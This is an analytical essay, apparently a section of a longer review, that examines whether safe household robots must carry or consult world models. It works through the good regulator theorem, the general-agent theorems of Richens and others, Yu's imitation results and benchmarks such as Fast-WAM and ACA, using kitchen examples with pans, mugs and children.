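Safety engineering has its own version of the last step. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, a textbook on the causes of accidents, any controller, human or automated, needs a model of the process it controls. The book attributes many accidents to a mismatch between the model and the process. The software of the Mars Polar Lander, for example, registered a landing that hadn't happened and shut down the descent engines. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that an agent must predict the outcomes of its actions to stay intact for long, and that the model it needs depends on how complex and fast-changing its environment is. That argument concerns harm to the agent, however, and a robot can hurt people without damaging itself, for example by pouring coffee on a child.

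These requirements can be very easy to meet. *Engineering a Safer World* counts a thermostat as having a model if it contains the current temperature, the target temperature and perhaps a few rules about how temperature changes. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) credit the worm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons, with a minimal implicit model that mainly represents its repertoire of movements, not its surroundings. A similar model in a robot would represent the motion of its arm but not the edge of the table.

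If such models are enough, the step is nearly true by definition. To support LeCun's conclusion, "model" has to mean something that can be used to predict what the push will do to the mug, the coffee and the child. Richens and colleagues' theorem on general agents formally supports a version of this, but only for agents that can reach many different goals.

A danger score is the clearest challenge to the stronger reading. Suppose engineers simulate a million pushes, record which ones injured someone, and train a safety critic to score any proposed push from 0 to 1. The robot refuses any push that scores above 0.1. Its choices vary with consequences, but the critic evaluates each push without predicting what will happen. Nobody can tell from a score of 0.8 whether the mug will break, the coffee will spill or the knife will fall.

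Ma and colleagues make two arguments against relying on such scores. One is that situations with the same score can require different responses. A push might score 0.3 because the mug is near the edge, in which case the robot should push it the other way. It might also score 0.3 because the table hides part of the floor where a child could be standing, in which case the robot should look first. This is a good argument against giving each situation a single number, but a weaker one against a robot that scores every available action, including looking and waiting, for usefulness as well as danger.

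Their other argument is that a score can't recover what the robot's internal representation has left out. That is true, but a forecast can't either. If the representation omits the child, any score or forecast computed from it will miss the danger to the child. As a remedy, Ma and colleagues suggest training one shared representation on several errors at once, L = L_dyn + λ_v L_value + λ_r L_risk + λ_m L_rec. The terms measure errors in predicting how the scene changes, how valuable actions are, how risky they are and how much room remains to recover. They offer this as an illustration, not a tested system. It would give the robot a trained-in model and keep the danger score.

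Hubert Dreyfus offers a more philosophical objection. Wheeler (2008) explains in *Cognition in Context* that Dreyfus thought the frame problem arises partly because researchers assume that internal representations guide intelligent behavior. On his view, a person who keeps hot coffee away from the edge of a table may not consult any inner description of what would happen. Defenders of world models can fairly ask how to build a machine that does the same. If nobody can answer, that is a reason to build world models, but it doesn't show that the alternative is impossible.

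### What the argument supports

The claims about harm and context are nearly certain once harms that a force limit can bound are excluded. It is also nearly certain that nobody can list all the situations in an open setting, and that a useful robot's choices must track danger wherever danger is common compared with the safety bound. How much of that danger lies in new situations, and whether cues fail there more often than predictions do, are empirical questions. Whether varied choices imply a model is also an empirical question, unless "model" is defined so loosely that a thermostat has one.

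If every step holds, the argument supports the encoded version of the claim as a practical necessity, but only for useful robots in open settings. The conclusion is that such a robot must carry a model of consequences, and a policy that maps images straight to movements could carry one in its trained weights. None of the steps is about how the robot was trained or what it computes before it moves.

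The argument also doesn't answer the earlier objection that a robot with a faulty model can be dangerous. In their review of driving models, Zeng and colleagues show parked vehicles disappearing between two consecutive frames of a generated video. A planner that lost track of the child in this way would push the mug.

To reach LeCun's version, in which the robot consults a model before acting, proponents must also show that in new situations no practical network can go straight from an image to a safe choice as reliably as one that first predicts the results of several actions. This premise may be true, but it is a claim about what networks can learn, and it doesn't follow from facts about mugs, tables or children.

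## What the theorems prove and what they leave open

Theorists have tried to prove the last step of the structural argument, from varied choices to a model. They assume that an agent performs well and work out what it must contain, whatever its design. Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, calls such results "selection theorems". These theorems are about performance, so applying them to safety requires a further argument.

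### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that holds an outcome steady by responding to disturbances, as a thermostat does with temperature. If the title were literally true, it would largely settle the dispute, because a safe robot has to keep the oil in the pan whatever happens around it.

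The theorem is about entropy, H = −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it rises as outcomes become more varied. For example, a robot might have to keep soup at a steady temperature on a burner that sometimes runs hot and sometimes runs weak. When the burner runs hot, choosing the knob setting at random can't make the soup's temperature more predictable than the best single setting would. A robot that minimizes entropy can therefore pair each state of the burner with one fixed setting, and this pairing is what the theorem's slogan means by a model of the burner.

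Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. They cite Wentworth's 2021 critique, which observes that this function could be trivial, as with the motionless robot discussed earlier. Richens and colleagues describe the theorem slightly differently, as showing that the best regulator must be deterministic, but they also deny that a deterministic policy is meaningful evidence of a model.

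Entropy also ignores whether an outcome is good, which is a drawback for safety. A robot that tips every mug onto the floor produces the same result each time, so it scores as well as a robot that never drops one.

### Competence at many goals

Richens and colleagues tried to prove something closer to the slogan by starting from competence at many goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent always observes the full state. They also assume that the agent's policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always lead to the same action.

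They also assume that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. This matters for safety because some accidents are irreversible. A robot can't undo a serious burn, for example, so strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to a kitchen where one could happen.

A simple goal is a set of desired states or actions, together with a time: now, on the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can form a chain, and the depth n is the number of goals in the chain. A goal can also include alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

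The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any policy could achieve, so failing at an impossible goal does not count against it. If the best possible maintenance robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

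The proof turns the either-or goals described earlier into a general procedure:

1. The researcher picks a state, an action and an outcome, such as a full pan, a quick lift and a spill.
2. The robot gets a goal with two alternatives. It can start with action A and then see at most k spills in m quick lifts, or start with action B and then see more than k.
3. The researcher raises k step by step and records the smallest k for which the robot starts with A.
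4. The estimated spill rate is (k − ½)/m.

A capable robot can always get back to a full pan between lifts, so its chance of success with each alternative depends only on the spill rate. In the earlier example, with ten lifts and a true rate of 0.2, the chances at k = 1 are 38% for A and 62% for B. At k = 2 they are 68% and 32%, so the best robot switches from B to A there. The estimated rate is (2 − 0.5)/10 = 0.15, which is 0.05 too low.

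A robot with δ = 0.1 has to make the same choices, because 38% is much less than nine-tenths of 62%. A less competent robot may switch its choice at a different point. With δ = 0.5, for example, it may already start with A at k = 1, and the estimate can fall to 0.05.

In general, if P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

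Each lift adds two goals to the chain (lift the pan, then get the right outcome), and the opening action adds one more, so n = 2m + 1. The error shrinks as goals get deeper, even for an agent that often fails. An agent with δ = 0.9 needs goals about nine times as deep as an agent with δ = 0.1 for the same guarantee. For an agent nearly optimal at deep goals, the error shrinks faster than in this formula, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

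The result covers any training method and any architecture, so a VLA that met the assumptions would encode a world model even if nobody had trained it to predict anything. The proof also doesn't need competence at every goal of depth n, since about n either-or goals are enough for each probability.

### Rare dangers

The bound is much less informative about rare events. The table shows the largest error it allows when n = 101 and δ = 0.1, which corresponds to 50 lifts.

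| True probability | Largest error allowed | Error as a multiple of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 (a spill when carrying quickly) | 0.060 | 0.3 |
| 0.02 (a spill when carrying slowly) | 0.021 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 (a rare hazard) | 0.0047 | 4.7 |

A model this accurate distinguishes quick carrying from slow carrying, because its estimate is at least 0.14 for quick carrying and at most about 0.04 for slow. For the rare hazard, the allowed error is nearly five times the hazard's probability, so estimates of zero and one in 200 would both satisfy the bound. The bound therefore doesn't require the robot's model to represent rare dangers.

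This follows from the either-or goals. An event with a probability of 0.001 has a 95% chance of not happening in 50 tries, so the best robot always commits to "at most k", even when k is zero. A robot that treated the event as impossible would make the same choices, and so would one that put its probability at 1%. The goals would need a depth of about 2,200, or 1,100 lifts, just to bring the allowed error down to the hazard's own probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with imperfect skill or a limited horizon may only need to learn the more common transitions.

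Goals that compare the hazard with a similarly rare event could reveal more. Suppose one quick lift in 1,000 burns the cook, and the kitchen also contains a fair coin. A robot with δ = 0.1 must choose the goal of nine heads in a row (probability 0.002) rather than a burn on the next lift, but must choose the burn rather than eleven heads in a row (probability 0.0005). From these two choices, an observer could infer that the probability of a burn is between about 0.0004 and 0.0022. These goals have a depth of less than 25, so a robot that was competent at every goal up to depth 101 would have to encode the hazard after all. But the proof doesn't use goals of this kind, and they require the robot to be competent at burning people, which nobody would ask of a kitchen robot.

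### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. They generated its transition probabilities at random, with at most five outcomes for each action in each state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behavior, with ten agents for each amount, then queried them with goals of depth 10 to 600.

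For agents with 10,000 steps of training, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 for goals of depth 10 and 0.034 for depth 50, and it leveled off at 0.031 from depth 200. For agents with 500 steps, it never fell below about 0.155 at any depth, presumably because the agents' own estimates were poor. Every agent failed completely at some goals of every depth, which violates the theorem's assumption about δ. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from the agents that did well on average, so it may work on agents that the theorem doesn't cover.

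An important limitation of the experiment is that its agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training steps and used those estimates to calculate its choices. The results show that the procedure can recover an existing model from an agent's choices alone, but not that a network trained to imitate demonstrations would form a model.

The experiment also barely tested rare events. With 100 combinations of state and action, 10,000 steps give about 100 tries of each, so an outcome with a probability of 0.001 would usually not occur even once in those 100 tries. An average error of 0.031 could hide a complete failure to represent such an outcome.

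### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

The paper's second theorem is about myopic agents, which pursue only goals that they must reach on the next step. Even if a myopic agent always chooses optimally, no procedure can recover the transition probabilities from its policy. The only error bound that holds in general is 1, which every guess satisfies.

For a goal of this kind, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, whether the probability of success is 0.1 or 0.9, so the agent's choices contain no information about that probability.

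This is an extreme case, because a robot whose actions make no difference can't cause or prevent harm. In a real kitchen, the choices of a myopic robot that always does what is best for keeping oil in the pan do show that carrying slowly is at least as good as carrying quickly, but they don't show either spill rate. A device that only has to prevent immediate harm, such as one that stops the arm when a hand comes close, may need only this kind of ranking. Delayed harm is a different problem. If the robot pushes a mug, the mug breaks, and a barefoot child walks in a minute later, the child's injury isn't a next-step outcome of the push.

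### Randomized agents and hidden states

Real robots never observe the full state, and many policies choose actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the first theorem to both cases.

Randomness makes it harder to recover the model because an agent can hedge. If it tosses a coin to decide between the two alternatives, it does at least half as well as the best possible agent and reveals nothing, so the extension requires δ to be less than one half. With m tries, the new bound is

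|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

The guarantee about rare dangers is even weaker for robots that act partly at random. For 50 tries and δ = 0.1, the allowed error at P = 0.5 rises from 0.075 to 0.12. For the hazard with a probability of 0.001, it rises from 0.0047 to 0.037, which is 37 times the probability.

Cifuentes also shows that a deterministic agent doesn't need to be competent at such complicated goals. The original either-or goals cover every order in which k spills can occur, so the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of lifts. In the new version, each goal has just two alternatives, such as three spills in a row or ten lifts in a row without one. This makes the assumption of competence easier to satisfy.

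Surprisingly, the same bound as for randomized agents holds when part of the state is hidden, even if every state looks identical to the agent. This is because the goals still refer to the true states. For example, a camera can't measure the temperature of oil, but a researcher can give the robot the goal that the oil passes 200 degrees on at least three of the next ten tries. To commit to the right alternative, the robot needs to encode how often that happens, even though it will never observe whether it succeeded. After committing, it can move at random and still be optimal, because the goals have no time limit. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if speed counted.

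If the goals refer only to observations, an agent may not need to know the true transition probabilities. When engineers judge a robot only by its own camera images, the theorem gives no reason to expect the robot to encode what happens outside the camera's view, where oil can still burn a child.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, handles hidden states differently, using tests in which the agent bets on whether a given series of actions will lead to a given observation. Nayebi assumes only that the agent does well on average, which is a much weaker assumption than competence at every goal, and proves that such an agent must usually bet correctly on tests whose outcomes aren't close to 50/50.

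Yes-or-no bets of this kind generally don't reveal the probabilities behind them. A robot should bet on a spill whether the probability of a spill is 0.6 or 0.9. To estimate the probability the robot uses, a researcher can ask it to choose between betting on the spill and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and then vary that chance. The chance at which the robot switches is roughly the probability it assigns to the spill.

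Another of Nayebi's results concerns memory. Imagine two situations that end with the same camera image, but a child walked behind the counter a moment ago in only one of them. Suppose the robot's next movement has a 90% chance of hitting someone if the child walked there and a 10% chance otherwise. (The theorem is general, and these figures are only an illustration.) A robot that keeps no record of the child must bet the same way in both situations on whether it will hit someone, so in one of them it wins 10% of the time when it could have won 90%. Its average shortfall from the best possible agent over the two situations, measured in the same relative way as δ, is at least 0.44.

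If a tenth of the tests involve confusions of this kind, a robot with no such memory has an overall shortfall of at least 0.044, so a robot that does better must be keeping track of the child. But if only one test in 10,000 involves such a confusion, the missing memory adds just 0.00004 to the shortfall, and good average performance implies almost nothing about whether the robot keeps track of children. Nayebi emphasizes that the tests determine what an agent has to represent, so the theorems can't show that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never require.

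### Changed environments

All these results assume that the environment's rules stay the same. Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must have learned if it can cope when the rules change.

For example, a kitchen robot might watch a pan and sound an alarm if the oil is dangerously hot. It can't see the temperature, but hot oil gives off smoke. Then someone installs an extractor fan that removes most of the smoke, and the robot receives this information. To decide whether a faint wisp now justifies an alarm, it has to represent that heat causes smoke and that removing the smoke doesn't cool the oil. A record of how often heat and smoke occur together isn't enough.

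Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments of the kind they study, an agent that makes the best choice after every change of this sort must have learned a causal model. The model covers everything that affects how good the outcome is, and specifies which variables cause which and with what probabilities. The proof resembles the one with either-or goals. A researcher asks what the agent would do under different mixtures of two changes and finds the mixture at which its decision changes. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong and some weak causal links may go undetected.

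A model of this kind contains more information than the transition function, which generally doesn't show whether heat causes smoke or smoke causes heat when the two change together. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in the same environment.

Of these theorems, this one comes closest to the premise that a safe robot must cope with situations it has never met. But it covers only decisions that don't affect the outcome by changing the environment. It applies to a camera that sounds an alarm, as long as the alarm doesn't change the temperature of the oil, but not to a robot arm that pushes a mug, because the push matters by changing where the mug is. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to actions like the push, since they made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs, but they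 don't prove this in that paper.

The theorem also requires the agent to cope with a very large set of changes, covering every variable in the environment. It proves what a robust agent must have learned, but does not prove that training will produce one. If whether heat causes smoke can't be determined from the training data, no amount of training on that data will make an agent robust in this sense.

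### From competence to safety

The theorem's competence requirement can conflict with safety, so the theorem applies best to a robot that would be good at causing accidents if asked. To be competent at the either-or goals about spills, a robot has to lift a full pan quickly again and again, and some of the goals require it to spill the oil. A safe kitchen robot would refuse, so its failure rate δ on those goals would be 1. The bound would then disappear, because 1 − δ would be zero. An observer might still learn something from the robot's first action, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

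A robot can also encode an accurate model that does nothing to prevent harm. If its goal is to get the pan to the back burner within five seconds, and only the quick lift is fast enough, the quick lift is the most competent choice, however much oil it spills. A policy could encode both spill rates exactly and still choose it. The model can prevent a burn only if the goal or some other part of the system counts a burn as bad.

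The theorems don't cover narrow machines. An arm that only moves empty pans between two racks can be safe and useful without being competent at chains of 101 goals, and the theorems leave open whether it encodes a world model. A household robot that can handle long and varied tasks is a better fit. If it satisfied the assumptions, it would encode a world model, as the weakest version of the claim requires. But it would have that model because it was general, and a dangerous robot with the same range of skills would have one too.

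The theorems also leave out some of the information needed to identify harm. Nayebi proves that even a perfectly recovered transition function doesn't in general determine what would have happened in the same case under a different action. An engineer would need to know that to tell the hard push from the gentle one in the earlier cat example.

A theorem about safety would have to start from a limit on harm. If a robot does useful work and makes only movements whose chance of injuring someone is below one in 1,000, an observer can tell from its choices which movements are acceptable but not how dangerous each one is, just as yes-or-no bets don't reveal a probability. If the robot also responded correctly whenever its owner changed the limit, to one in 100 or one in 10,000, the observer could work out the chance of injury for each movement, much as Nayebi does with lotteries. But a good safety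 critic provides this same number, so meeting even the stricter requirement wouldn't show that the robot could predict what its movements would do.

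## Predicting the future versus comparing actions

A robot can predict the future well without being able to predict what its own movements would do. Suppose a kitchen robot learns from recordings of cooks who carry pans of oil slowly on 95% of trips and quickly on the other 5%. As in the earlier example, quick carrying spills oil one time in five and slow carrying one time in fifty, so oil spills on 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 2.9% of the recorded trips. A model that forecasts a 2.9% chance of a spill matches the recordings exactly, but it overstates the risk of slow carrying and puts the risk of quick carrying at about a seventh of its true value.

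The forecast, P(Y | H), describes what usually happens next, where Y is the outcome and H is everything the robot has observed so far. To choose a movement, the robot needs P(Y | H, do(A = a)), which describes what would happen if it made movement a. The "do" marks an intervention, meaning that the robot sets the action and the cooks no longer choose it.

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves that more training can't close this gap for a predictor that doesn't take the action as an input. The predictor's average error, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far a forecast is from the truth), can't fall below the amount of information the action gives about the outcome. This minimum is zero only if every action leads to the same results. If a tester asks about quick and slow carrying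 equally often, the best single forecast is 11%, which is nine percentage points off for each, while a model that takes the action as an input can be right about both.

### How a world-action model imitates

Some WAMs predict a future and then infer the action that goes with it. If engineers train both steps on the cooks' recordings, the robot moves the pan as follows:

1. It draws a future from its forecast, which is a spill with probability 0.029 and no spill with probability 0.971.
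2. It estimates how often the cooks moved quickly on trips that ended that way. The answer is 34.5% for trips with a spill (0.01 / 0.029) and 4.1% for trips without one (0.04 / 0.971).
3. It carries the pan quickly with that probability, and slowly otherwise.

Overall, the robot carries the pan quickly on 0.029 × 0.345 + 0.971 × 0.041 = 5% of trips, exactly as often as the cooks did. This isn't a coincidence of the numbers. For any action a,

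Σ_y p(y | h) p(a | h, y) = p(a | h),

and p(a | h) is also the target of behavior cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions without predicting anything. In the ideal limit, then, the WAM and the behavior-cloning policy choose each action equally often.

When the robot samples a future with oil on the stove, it then chooses a movement that fits that future. Quick carrying becomes about eight times as likely as after a forecast of no spill, so predicting a spill doesn't make the robot more careful here.

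Yu assumes that both robots receive the same observations and learn from the same recordings, that their networks can represent the true probabilities, and that training finds the best solution for unlimited data. The WAM must also draw futures in proportion to their probability. If the cooks also chose their movements using only information available to the robots, both robots' complete runs have the same distribution as the cooks' runs. Any statistic computed from these runs, including the number of people burned, then has the same distribution for both robots and the cooks.

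Real robots don't meet these conditions. Yu shows that if two policies' action probabilities differ by at most ε at each step, the probability of any event over T steps can differ by up to 1 − (1 − ε)^T. For ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, this bound is 63 percentage points, so two real robots trained on the same recordings could have very different accident rates.

Designers can also break the equivalence on purpose, for example by having the WAM always pick the most likely future. In the kitchen, that future has no spill. But the robot would still carry the pan quickly on 4.1% of trips. Its spill rate would fall only from 2.9% to 2.7%, because most quick trips also end without a spill.

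### Comparing actions with the same network

The WAM in this example has enough information to do better. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a spill given quick carrying is 0.029 × 0.345 / 0.05 = 0.2, and the same calculation gives 0.02 for slow carrying. Engineers can therefore fix each candidate action, calculate its spill rate and score the action. With the earlier penalty of 50 points for spilled hot oil, quick carrying scores −7.6 and slow carrying 0.96. A robot that chooses the action with the higher score always carries the pan slowly, and its spill rate falls to 2%.

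The network is unchanged, so both robots have the same trained-in model, but only one of them consults it. The average score rises from 0.53 to 0.96, and this gain exactly equals the cooks' shortfall from the best policy. Yu proves that this equality holds in general when the model is exact, so comparing actions gains nothing over imitating perfect demonstrators.

The calculation depends on two conditions that can easily fail in a kitchen. The cooks must have tried every movement the robot considers, and the recordings must include everything that influenced both the cooks' choices and the outcomes.

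### What demonstrations leave out

If no cook ever carried a pan quickly, the calculation above divides by zero. The recordings would be the same whether carrying a pan quickly always spilled oil or never did.

Hidden information causes a different problem, even when the cooks tried every movement. Suppose half the pans are nearly empty, and the cook can feel this but the robot can't detect it. The cook carries the nearly empty pans quickly and the full ones slowly. In the recordings, pans carried quickly never spill, and pans carried slowly spill 2% of the time. A robot that relies on these figures will carry every pan quickly and spill a fifth of the full ones.

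| Who carries the pans | How they choose | Trips with a spill |
|---|---|---|
| The cook | By the weight of the pan | 1% |
| A robot that imitates | Quickly half the time, whatever the weight | 5.5% |
| A robot that compares actions using the recordings | Always quickly | 10% |

In this kitchen, consulting a world model makes the robot more dangerous than copying does. Neither more recordings of the same kind nor a larger network would help.

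Yu uses two simple environments to show how much this lack of information can hurt performance. Each has one situation and two actions. The demonstrators always take the familiar action, say lifting the pan, which always scores ½. Sliding the pan, which nobody has tried, scores 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the recordings are identical in both.

A learner that has only the recordings must behave the same way in both environments. If it slides the pan with probability p, its regret (the best available score minus its own average score) is (1 − p)/2 where sliding is good and p/2 where sliding is bad.

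| Probability of sliding | Regret where sliding is good | Regret where sliding is bad | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (both kinds of imitator) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No choice of p brings the worst-case regret below ¼. Behavior cloning and the imitating WAM both have a worst-case regret of ½. But a learner that observes the result of sliding the pan once can identify its environment and have zero regret from then on.

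The theorem covers missed opportunities as well as accidents, so it supports only limited conclusions about safety. If a score of 0 means that someone gets burned, the imitator is the safest robot in the table, because it never slides the pan and always scores ½. Its regret comes entirely from the environment where sliding would have been better. The learner with the lowest worst-case regret slides the pan half the time, so in the environment where sliding is bad, it burns someone on half its attempts.

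The informative trial can itself cause the accident. The regret calculation starts after the trial, so it leaves out any harm the trial does. Engineers would want to slide a pan of cold water instead, or use a simulator, but they would then have to assume that the result also holds for hot oil.

The example is also deliberately a worst case. A robot that had learned elsewhere that pans catch on rough burners might rule out one of the two environments without a trial. The theorem shows that recordings alone can't always identify the best action, but it doesn't show that they usually fail to do so.

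### Training on video or imagining while acting

Fast-WAM tests what prediction contributes when data and networks are limited. The part of its network that produces movements can't read the future video frames during training, so the robot can act without them. Yuan and colleagues compared Fast-WAM with three variants built from the same pretrained video generator.

The policies learned the RoboTwin tasks from 27,500 demonstrations. The table shows the earlier RoboTwin results alongside results on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 tasks for a one-armed robot.

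| Version | Predicts video in training | Generates the future when acting | Success on RoboTwin | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and movements together | Yes | Yes | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first, then movements | Yes | Yes | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | No | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

On a real robot folding towels, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time, far below the other three. Generating the future before acting made little difference to the averages but a large difference on some tasks. Fast-WAM succeeded at pressing a stapler on about 94% of trials, compared with 51% and 54% for the two versions that generated the future first. Those two versions did better at moving a can next to a pot, with 98% and 99% against Fast-WAM's 89%.

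These results fit Yu's theorem fairly well. The two imagining versions generate a future that resembles the demonstrations, along with the movements that go with it. They never compare one movement with another, so in the ideal limit all four versions would behave alike. The drop without video training comes from how well a real network learns from limited data, which the theorem doesn't cover. The experiment is good evidence that predicting video helps a robot learn, but it doesn't count against LeCun's planner, because none of the four versions plans in his sense.

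The response times that Yuan and colleagues report are relevant to safety, which none of these success rates measures. Fast-WAM takes 190 milliseconds to produce its next movements, while the version that generates video first takes 810. An arm moving at half a meter per second travels about 10 centimeters in 190 milliseconds and 40 centimeters in 810, so a robot that generates video first may react too late to avoid a child's hand.

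### Choosing among imagined outcomes

Other robots do compare actions. In best-of-N selection, a WAM generates several candidate movements and predicts the result of each, and the robot executes the one whose result looks best. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, measured how much this could improve performance. They used simulators that can be reset exactly, so they could execute every candidate from the same state, which is the kind of intervention Yu calls for.

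An earlier study, *Beyond Visual Quality*, let a WAM propose 16 movements, tried each one once and counted how often at least one led to success. Gao and colleagues repeated this and found that choosing the best movement in hindsight raised success from 46.1% to 58.3%. But much of what happens after a movement is random. If 16 people each toss a coin, at least one will almost certainly get heads, but anyone who does is no more likely than the others to get heads again. When the researchers ran each candidate several times, a selector given three results for every candidate improved success on a new run by less than one percentage point.

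The 16 candidate movements were nearly identical, with the final positions of the robot's hand only a few millimeters apart. To create real alternatives, the researchers shifted the proposed movement by roughly 2 to 10 centimeters in six directions. The best candidate then beat the original movement by 4.5 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model and task. With the largest shifts, though, the average candidate was 7 to 14 points worse than the original, so a robot that considers real alternatives needs to rank them well rather than choose at random.

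Cosmos Policy, the WAM they studied most closely, has a built-in value score for situations. After extra training, this score was good at separating situations that would end in success from those that would end in failure. But when it ranked the candidate movements within one situation, its ranking had an average correlation of 0.01 with how well the movements turned out. A simple readout of the imagined futures reached 0.19, about as good as the same readout of the real futures (0.15). A safety critic can likewise be accurate about which situations are dangerous and still fail to identify the least dangerous movement.

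Gao and colleagues then built a selector that first predicts whether the robot's planned movement will fail. If so, a second part simulates 12 shifted versions of the movement and ranks them. The selector raised the success rate from 76.9% to 81.6% on familiar tasks and from 62.6% to 69.8% on tasks it had not been trained on. Comparing actions also caused new failures. On the unfamiliar tasks, 62 episodes went from failing on all three attempts to succeeding on all three, while 26 went from three successes to three failures.

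It is less clear that imagining the future produced the gain. The survey by Wang, Cheng and colleagues calls a world model "actionable" if its predictions both change decisions and improve results under matched conditions. The selector does both, but not under matched conditions. It makes about 17 extra imagination passes per episode, and it was trained on some 30,000 simulated runs, many of which showed what happens after a shifted movement. The original policy had no such data. On familiar tasks, a ranker given only the current scene and the direction of the shift gained 1.9 points per decision in cross-validation, compared with 2.5 for the full version. Most of the benefit on those tasks may therefore have come from trying alternative movements in the simulator, not from imagining them when the robot acts.

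### Models that respond weakly to the action

A model can take the action as an input and still make little use of it. If the pan reaches the back burner in nearly every recording, a model can predict the next image well by continuing the motion in the previous images, regardless of the robot's planned movement.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) devised a direct check for this in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*. They took a recorded step (a state, an action and the result) and changed only the action given to the model. A good model should predict the recorded result best when given the action that produced it. In all four simulated environments, they found actions close to the recorded one that gave the model a lower error. When they executed such actions in the simulator, the results were on average some distance from the recorded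 result. A planner with the recorded result as its goal would therefore rank an action that misses the goal above the one that reached it.

Their remedy adds a penalty, which they call ACA, to training. For each recorded action a, the method searches for a nearby action â from which the model predicts the recorded result more accurately than from a, even though a produced that result. It then penalizes max{0, average of E(a) − E(â)}, where E is the error in predicting the recorded result and the average is over a batch of examples. The table shows how often planners reached their goals with and without ACA. LeWM is a model that LeCun helped develop, and SMWM is a similar model that also learns to infer the action from its result.

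| Model used by the planner | Reacher (robot arm) | Push-T (pushing a block) | TwoRoom (navigation, strict rules) | Cube (gripper, strict rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, random actions | 14.0% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Trained only to predict | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| LeWM | 67.0% | 81.0% | 73.8% | 30.8% |
| LeWM with ACA | 72.0% | 83.2% | 79.4% | 34.0% |
| SMWM | 66.0% | 81.4% | 82.0% | 66.2% |
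| SMWM with ACA | 71.4% | 84.4% | 95.8% | 72.4% |

The planner whose model was trained only to predict did no better than random actions. That model predicts its own compressed description of the next image, so it can reach zero error by giving every image the same description, which makes it useless for planning. LeWM and SMWM both include a safeguard against this, so the second row shows the danger of relying on low error in general, not just the danger of weak responses to actions.

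The gains from the penalty are mostly modest. Wang, Gao and colleagues tuned its settings for each environment and tested only one trained copy of each model, with five random seeds for the planner, so some of the smaller differences might disappear if the models were retrained. But the improvement appears in every column, so weak responses to actions were probably part of the problem.

*UWM-JEPA* (Radha and Goktas, 2026) gives a more extreme example from a small simulated system. When the model was trained on recorded futures, the part of it that represents the action shrank to about 3% of the size of the part that represents everything else. The two parts were about equal after training on simulated results of newly chosen actions, but simulators that can supply such results are rarely available for real kitchens.

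### Which kind of world model could prevent harm

The criterion of Wang, Cheng and colleagues can be stated for safety. Let D(h, M) be the decision after history h when the model M is available, D(h, ∅) the decision without it, and U a measure of the outcome. The model is actionable if

D(h, M) ≠ D(h, ∅) and E[U(D(h, M))] > E[U(D(h, ∅))].

The survey lists safety as one possible choice of U, along with task success and several others. Under the earlier scoring for pans of cold water, a robot that imitates the cooks averages 1.95 points and spills on 2.9% of trips. A robot that compares the two movements always carries the pan quickly, which raises its average to 2.2 points and its spill rate to 20%. Its world model is therefore actionable if U is the points scored, but makes things worse if U counts spills. Fast-WAM, the best-of-N selector and the ACA planners all used task success or distance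 to a goal as U, rather than collisions or constraint violations.

Encoding a model isn't enough to pass this test. If engineers extracted the model to check the robot's plans, as suggested earlier, the checker would be using it.

A trained-in world model can make a robot safer by helping it learn careful behavior from limited data. Engineers could test this by repeating Fast-WAM's comparison and counting injuries or near misses. But imitation training doesn't optimize a policy to be safer than its demonstrators, even if the training also includes prediction.

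A robot can itself reject a movement because of what it would cause only if it consults a world model when choosing actions. This is the strongest part of LeCun's argument. But the model must be right about movements the cooks avoided in their demonstrations, its predictions must depend on the action the planner proposes, and the planner must give harm enough weight. If any of these conditions fails, comparing actions can make the robot more dangerous than copying the cooks would.

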